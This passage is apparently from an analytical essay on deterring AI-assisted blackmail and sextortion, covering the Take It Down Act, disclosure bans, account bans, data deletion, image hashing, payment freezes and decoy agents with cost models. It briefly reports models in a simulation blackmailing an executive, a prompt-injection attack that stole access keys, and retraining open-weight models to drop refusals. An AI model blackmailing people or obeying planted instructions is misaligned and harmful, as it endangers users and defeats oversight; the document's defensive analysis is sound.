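### Taking images down

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the person pictured is a minor. The Act also punishes threats to publish such images if the threat is meant to extort, coerce, intimidate or cause distress. The blackmailer doesn't have to ask for money, so the Act covers demands for more images, which a state law limited to demands for property might miss.

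Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

Removal reduces the loss from exposure, L. If quick removal halves L from $1,000 to $500 and the chances of exposure stay the same, the most A should pay falls from $400 to $200. Just as importantly, a frightened teenager can learn that the picture may not stay online forever. Levy's theory supports this kind of law better than the other theories do, because the law reduces fear even when the blackmailer stays free and nobody has paid.

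A blackmailer can do a lot of damage within the 48 hours that platforms have to remove a picture. The removal rules don't cover email, so he can still send the picture to the victim's parents. The rules also don't help someone blackmailed over an affair or a debt. Digital-rights groups object that a platform facing a short deadline will delete lawful pictures rather than check whether a complaint is genuine. That risk grows if software can send thousands of complaints.

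### Banning the disclosure itself

If it were illegal to reveal A's drinking, the paradox of blackmail would disappear, because B would be threatening to commit an offence. Hanson thinks defenders of blackmail law have to explain why they don't also ban such revelations. In *Checkmate On Blackmail*, he compares the present law with two alternatives, banning gossip or allowing every offer to keep quiet, and finds no good argument that the present law is better than both.

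Hanson argues that a gossip ban could work. He says the Romans managed one, and that modern libel law does much the same thing but also requires the statement to be false. Dropping that requirement would make cases easier to prove, though it would also let a corrupt official sue people for telling the truth about him.

Shavell's argument that a ban on blackmail frees people from fear seems to support a ban on gossip too, since a person may fear the newspapers as much as a blackmailer. Anyone who wants to ban blackmail but not gossip has to argue that the public gets something from free disclosure that it doesn't get from blackmail. Lindgren and Miceli can argue this because, in their accounts, third parties need the information. For example, a wife can't act on an affair if the neighbours aren't allowed to tell her about it.

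A disclosure ban would also deter whistleblowers more easily than blackmailers. In the earlier example, a blackmailer with 1,000 more people to threaten could gain up to $5,000 by publishing A's secret. If his chance of conviction is one in 1,000, the penalty would need to cost him as much as $5 million to deter him. An employee who wants to report that her company sells unsafe toys may have nothing to gain, and everyone will know who spoke, so even a small fine could silence her.

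Narrower bans avoid much of this problem. The Take It Down Act restricts one kind of content that the public seldom needs to see. Laws can also restrict information by how someone got it, and Hanson himself mentions laws against hidden bugs and hacking. A ban on publishing stolen mail would cover most of what an AI agent finds in a mailbox it has broken into, while leaving neighbours free to talk about what they saw in the street.

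Even that ban would be limited in the United States. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a union dispute, because he had no part in the recording and the subject was of public concern. The decision would probably protect a newspaper that received Enron's stolen recordings about an invented shutdown, but a website that published details of a trader's affair would have a much weaker claim to that protection.

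## Technical deterrents: raising the cost of an attempt

Prison and fines have little effect on an operator whom nobody can identify. Technical measures can make blackmail more expensive or less rewarding even if the operator stays anonymous. In the profit condition, q × P > c + s, some of them raise the cost of an attempt (c), and others lower the chance of a payment (q) or its size (P). (The dollar figures in the examples that follow are illustrative.)

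### Refusals and account bans

A company that runs AI models on its own servers can train them to refuse to help with blackmail and watch for customers who get around the refusals. After the extortion campaign against 17 organisations, Anthropic banned the accounts involved, built an automated tool to detect similar activity and shared technical details with the authorities, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Anthropic later analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed.

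A ban raises an operator's costs much only if it comes quickly. Suppose replacing an account costs $100. If the company bans each account after it has been used to read 1,000 mailboxes, the bans add 10 cents per mailbox, compared with $10 if it bans each account after ten mailboxes, which is as much as the average attempt brings in.

Some criminals avoid paying for replacement access by stealing it. One extortion group that Anthropic investigated took a victim's API key, a code that lets software use a model through the owner's account, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The owner of a stolen key pays for the computing and appears to be the source of the activity.

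Monitoring can also conflict with privacy, because a company that stores conversations to look for misuse creates another archive worth stealing. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a system that tries to avoid this by combining automated monitoring with zero data retention.

Refusals and monitoring are less effective for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing, and its developer can't see what people do with it. Developers also can't leave out the skills blackmail requires, because those skills are mostly ordinary reading and writing.

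The price of an open-weight model therefore limits how much the safeguards on other models can add to c. If a closed model can read a mailbox for 50 cents and an open-weight model can do it equally well for $1, even perfect monitoring of the closed model adds only 50 cents. In the Enron experiment, only one leading closed model could find the affair reliably, so a refusal from that model would have been a serious obstacle until an open-weight model caught up.

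Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the costs of cyberattacks in general have already fallen for attackers, largely because they can combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

### Giving a search less to find

The NCSC says good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Keeping intruders out is the best protection for an email account, but its owner can also keep less in it for an intruder to find.

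Suppose the owner of a mailbox with ten years of messages deletes everything older than two years. If each year contains equally many secrets, q falls from 2% to 0.4%, and average takings fall from $10 to $2. Reading the mailbox also costs less, 20 cents instead of $1, so the search is still profitable. Deletion stops the operator only if there is another cost that doesn't shrink with the mailbox. If breaking into each mailbox costs $5, for example, deletion turns a $4 profit into a $3.20 loss.

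Deleting a message doesn't remove other people's copies, and an affair usually leaves evidence in at least two mailboxes. Companies also hold a great deal of information about their customers. They will tend to keep more of it than is good for those customers, because a company that deletes old records gives up data it might have used, while the customers get most of the benefit. Deletion can also hide wrongdoing. If Enron had quickly erased its recordings, nobody could have found the conversation about inventing a reason for a shutdown. For anyone who thinks blackmail mainly harms third parties, that is a reason against deletion.

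Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects files on a stolen laptop or server, but it doesn't stop a thief who logs in as the owner. Attackers will probably respond by targeting passwords and unlocked devices.

Mailbox owners can use the same tools as blackmailers. A model that can find secrets in a mailbox, as in the Enron experiment by Carlini and colleagues, could also identify what the owner should delete.

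An attacker who can influence a personal AI assistant may be able to reach everything it can read. Anthropic described a case in which a criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system and obtained the access keys it held. An assistant's owner can limit the damage by letting it read only the mail it needs for a task and by requiring approval before it writes to anyone new. Either limit would probably have stopped the models in Anthropic's simulation from blackmailing an executive named Kyle.

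Approvals take time, though, and a user who sees 50 requests a day will probably start accepting them without reading. These limits protect people from assistants that go wrong or are taken over by someone else, but not from an operator who builds an agent for blackmail and has no reason to restrict it.

### Blocking images and identifying fakes

An image-matching service can block a picture without anyone at the service seeing it. Software on the victim's phone turns the picture into a short code, called a hash, and sends only the code. Participating platforms compare it with the codes of new uploads and block any match. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs such a service for people who were under 18 in the picture. Matching also works for fakes if the victim has a copy, which blackmailers often send as proof.

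Matching can stop a picture before anyone sees it, whereas the American removal rules give platforms 48 hours to take it down. Suppose exposure would cost A $1,000, of which $700 comes from posts on large platforms and $300 from copies sent directly to friends and family. If matching blocks all the posts, the loss falls to $300. Under the earlier formula, (r − k) × L, the most A should pay falls from $400 to $120.

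Blackmailers can alter a picture to get past blocking, so services match pictures using codes that change little when a picture is altered. Looser matching, however, also blocks more innocent pictures. Blackmailers can still send pictures through email, encrypted messages and platforms that don't take part in the matching.

Provenance marks record where a picture came from. A camera can attach a signed record to a photograph, and an image generator can hide a watermark in every image it makes. A missing watermark proves little, because someone who runs an open-weight image model can leave it out. Detection software looks for other traces of generation, but forgers can keep adjusting a picture until the software no longer flags it.

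Both methods make A's followers less likely to believe a fabricated picture, which reduces the maximum A should pay to suppress it. But a signed record would also make B's genuine photograph more valuable, because A could no longer call it a fake. Sexual images can humiliate even when people know they are fake, so blocking them is likely to help more than either method.

### Tracing and freezing payments

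Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer publicly, so investigators can follow hush money from one address to the next. The record doesn't contain names, but an offender who wants to convert the payment to ordinary money usually has to use an exchange. Many exchanges identify their customers and can freeze their accounts. Some issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze the coins themselves.

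If an attempt costs $1 and brings in $10 on average, an operator profits until freezes stop 90% of payments. Freezes also need to be fast, because software can move money on within minutes, while an ashamed victim may take weeks to report a payment or never report it.

Victims of bank-transfer scams rarely get their money back. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle. In 2023, when scammers had tricked customers into sending money, those banks reimbursed them only 12% of the time. For payments that customers hadn't authorised, the rate was 38%, down from 62% in 2019.

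Reimbursement helps victims but doesn't deter criminals, who keep the money while the bank bears the loss. It could even encourage blackmail, since someone who expects a refund has less reason to refuse a demand. Freezing the money before the criminal can spend it avoids this problem.

### Decoy agents

A decoy agent pretends to be a victim. It wastes the criminal's time, but its main purpose is to find out which account the criminal wants the money sent to, so that a bank or exchange can close it. Hobbyists have long done this by hand and call it scambaiting.

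*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system that used ChatGPT to get scammers to reveal their payment details. Over five months, the system posed as ten invented people and wrote to 2,638 email addresses that spam traps and similar sources had linked to scammers. A person checked each message before it went out. Of the scammers, 48.7% replied, and about 32% of those revealed payment details, which is roughly 400 disclosures, or 15% of the addresses. Conversations with scammers who replied averaged 13 messages over ten and a half days. The company that ran the system passed the details to banks and the authorities. These figures count disclosures, not frozen accounts, so they don't show how much money the scammers lost.

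Yao and colleagues tested LURE, a chatbot that used GPT-4 to pose as a customer of people selling sexual video chats on Telegram. Offenders sometimes record these chats and use the recordings for sextortion. LURE began by asking about prices, and could read payment codes inside pictures. Of 53 sellers, 15 never replied, eight broke off the conversation and 30 gave at least one way to pay. Nearly three-quarters of the 62 payment methods they provided ran through the Chinese services Alipay, WeChat and QQ, and about a quarter used a dollar stablecoin. The study was small because researchers reviewed every message to avoid harming anyone.

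Sellers expect to tell customers how to pay, so these results may not apply to other criminals. But a blackmailer also has to tell victims where to send money, and usually does so much earlier than a romance scammer. Decoys should work best against sextortion, because those offenders approach strangers. To catch an operator who works from stolen mailboxes, defenders would have to create a whole fake mailbox containing a plausible secret.

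Decoys also raise the cost of each real victim. If d is the share of apparent targets that are decoys and m is the cost of a conversation, an operator pays

m / (1 − d)

for each conversation with a real person. If nine in ten apparent targets are decoys, a $1 conversation costs $10 per real one. The table assumes that 2% of real targets pay $500 each and that conversation is the only cost.

| Share of decoys | Cost per real target | Cost per paying victim | Profit per paying victim |
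|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | $50 | $450 |
| Half | $2 | $100 | $400 |
| Nine in ten | $10 | $500 | $0 |
| 99 in 100 | $100 | $5,000 | $4,500 loss |

Wasting an AI agent's time with decoys is a weak deterrent. Nine decoys for every real target is already a lot, and defenders need more as conversations get cheaper. If a conversation costs 10 cents, they need 99 decoys for every real target before the operator stops making money.

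Losing payment accounts can cost an operator much more. Suppose one decoy in five gets an account closed, and each account costs $200 to replace. Each decoy then costs the operator $41 on average, including $1 for the conversation, while each real target brings in a profit of $9. The operator loses money once decoys make up more than 18% of targets. This depends on banks acting on the information. It also works less well against cryptocurrency because a new address costs nothing, so the operator loses something valuable only if the trail leads to frozen funds or an exchange account.

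### The contest between decoys and criminals

Criminals will try to avoid decoys. Satyam and colleagues model this as a game in which an AI scammer doesn't know whether it is talking to a real victim or a decoy. After each message, it updates its belief using Bayes' rule:

new p = p × v / (p × v + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the scammer's belief that the target is real, v is the chance that a real victim would send a given reply, and b is the chance that a decoy would. Suppose the scammer is 70% sure that the target is real and gets a reply that 20% of victims but 40% of decoys would send. Its confidence falls to 54%, and after enough replies like this it gives up.

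In the simulations, scamming became unprofitable when decoys made up somewhere between 55% and 60% of targets. Decoys collected the most payment details when they made up around 45% of targets, because scammers who expect more decoys than that abandon conversations early. Real victims who stayed in the model still paid about half the time across most of the range of decoy shares.

That threshold is well below nine in ten because conversations with decoys are expensive in the model. Ten exchanges with a decoy cost the scammer half of what a payment brings in. That cost may be reasonable for a business that employs people, but an AI agent's messages cost far less. When Satyam and colleagues cut the cost per exchange to an eighth, the scammer's average payoff rose by more than a third. The scammer also stayed in conversations longer, and the share of decoys that obtained payment details rose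 from 22% to 32%. So cheap agents waste less money on decoys but may reveal more of the accounts used to collect payments.

If scammers get much better at recognising decoys and the decoys don't change, the share of decoys that obtain payment details falls from 22.9% to 2.4%. If only the decoys improve, by writing more like real victims, it rises to 51.8%. Satyam and colleagues conclude that the decoys come out ahead when both sides improve at the same pace, but in each of their "equal pace" examples the decoys have improved more. In the last one, the decoys score 0.75 for imitation and the scammers score 0.5 for detection. It also isn't clear that the two scales are comparable, so the model doesn't show which side would win.

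A blackmailer may also be able to spot an invented victim more reliably by checking the target's social connections than by conversation. A threat works only if real people would care about the secret, so an invented victim needs convincing friends, relatives and colleagues. But a criminal who screens targets strictly will wrongly reject some real people, who then escape.

The model's most worrying result for defenders is that a fixed number of decoys becomes less effective as the number of targets grows. With eight times as many targets, the scammer's average payoff nearly doubled, and the scammer held almost four times as many conversations before running out of payment accounts. AI agents let operators approach more people, so defenders have to add decoys to keep the same ratio of decoys to targets.

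### Who pays, and where attackers go next

| Measure | Who mainly pays | Who mainly benefits | How attackers can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and bans | AI companies, and honest users whom filters block by mistake | All potential victims | Use open-weight models or stolen access |
| Deletion and encryption | Whoever holds the data | The people it concerns | Look for other copies or steal passwords |
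| Limits on assistants | The user, in time and convenience | The user and anyone who writes to them | Attack the account directly |
| Freezing payments | Banks, exchanges and the police | All potential victims | Use exchanges that don't cooperate |
| Image matching | Platforms and charities | People who know that a picture exists | Send the picture privately |
| Provenance and detection | Camera makers, AI companies and platforms | People whom fakes would discredit | Use unmarked generators |
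| Decoys | Whoever runs them | All potential victims | Screen targets more carefully |

Organisations may spend too little on a measure that helps everyone. Suppose a bank could spend $1 million on decoys and prevent $5 million of losses, spread equally over ten banks. It would reduce its own losses by only $500,000, so it wouldn't pay for the decoys alone, although all ten banks would gain by sharing the cost. Satyam and colleagues conclude that one organisation can gather useful information with decoys, but that making scams unprofitable would take many organisations working together.

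Protection that attackers can see may send them to someone else. A person who blackmails by hand and has time for 50 victims will skip an encrypted mailbox and try the next one. If only large platforms match images, offenders have a reason to use small ones.

AI agents can reduce displacement, in which protecting one target sends attackers to another. An operator who already searches every mailbox worth $1 cannot replace a lost victim with a new one, so protecting one mailbox reduces the total number of victims. But being better protected than other targets no longer helps much. Martin reports a similar warning from Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, that attackers can now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate. Displacement remains likely where attacks still depend on a scarce resource, such as people skilled at breaking into well-defended systems.

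Some protections also help people who don't use them. Suppose a program has 500 users, each worth $9 to a blackmailer, and finding a way in costs $1,000. The attack earns $3,500 in profit. If 400 users encrypt their files so that a thief can't read them, the other 100 are worth only $900, and the attack no longer pays. Payment freezes and convincing decoys can have the same effect on a larger scale, because an operator can't tell in advance which payments will be frozen or which targets are decoys.
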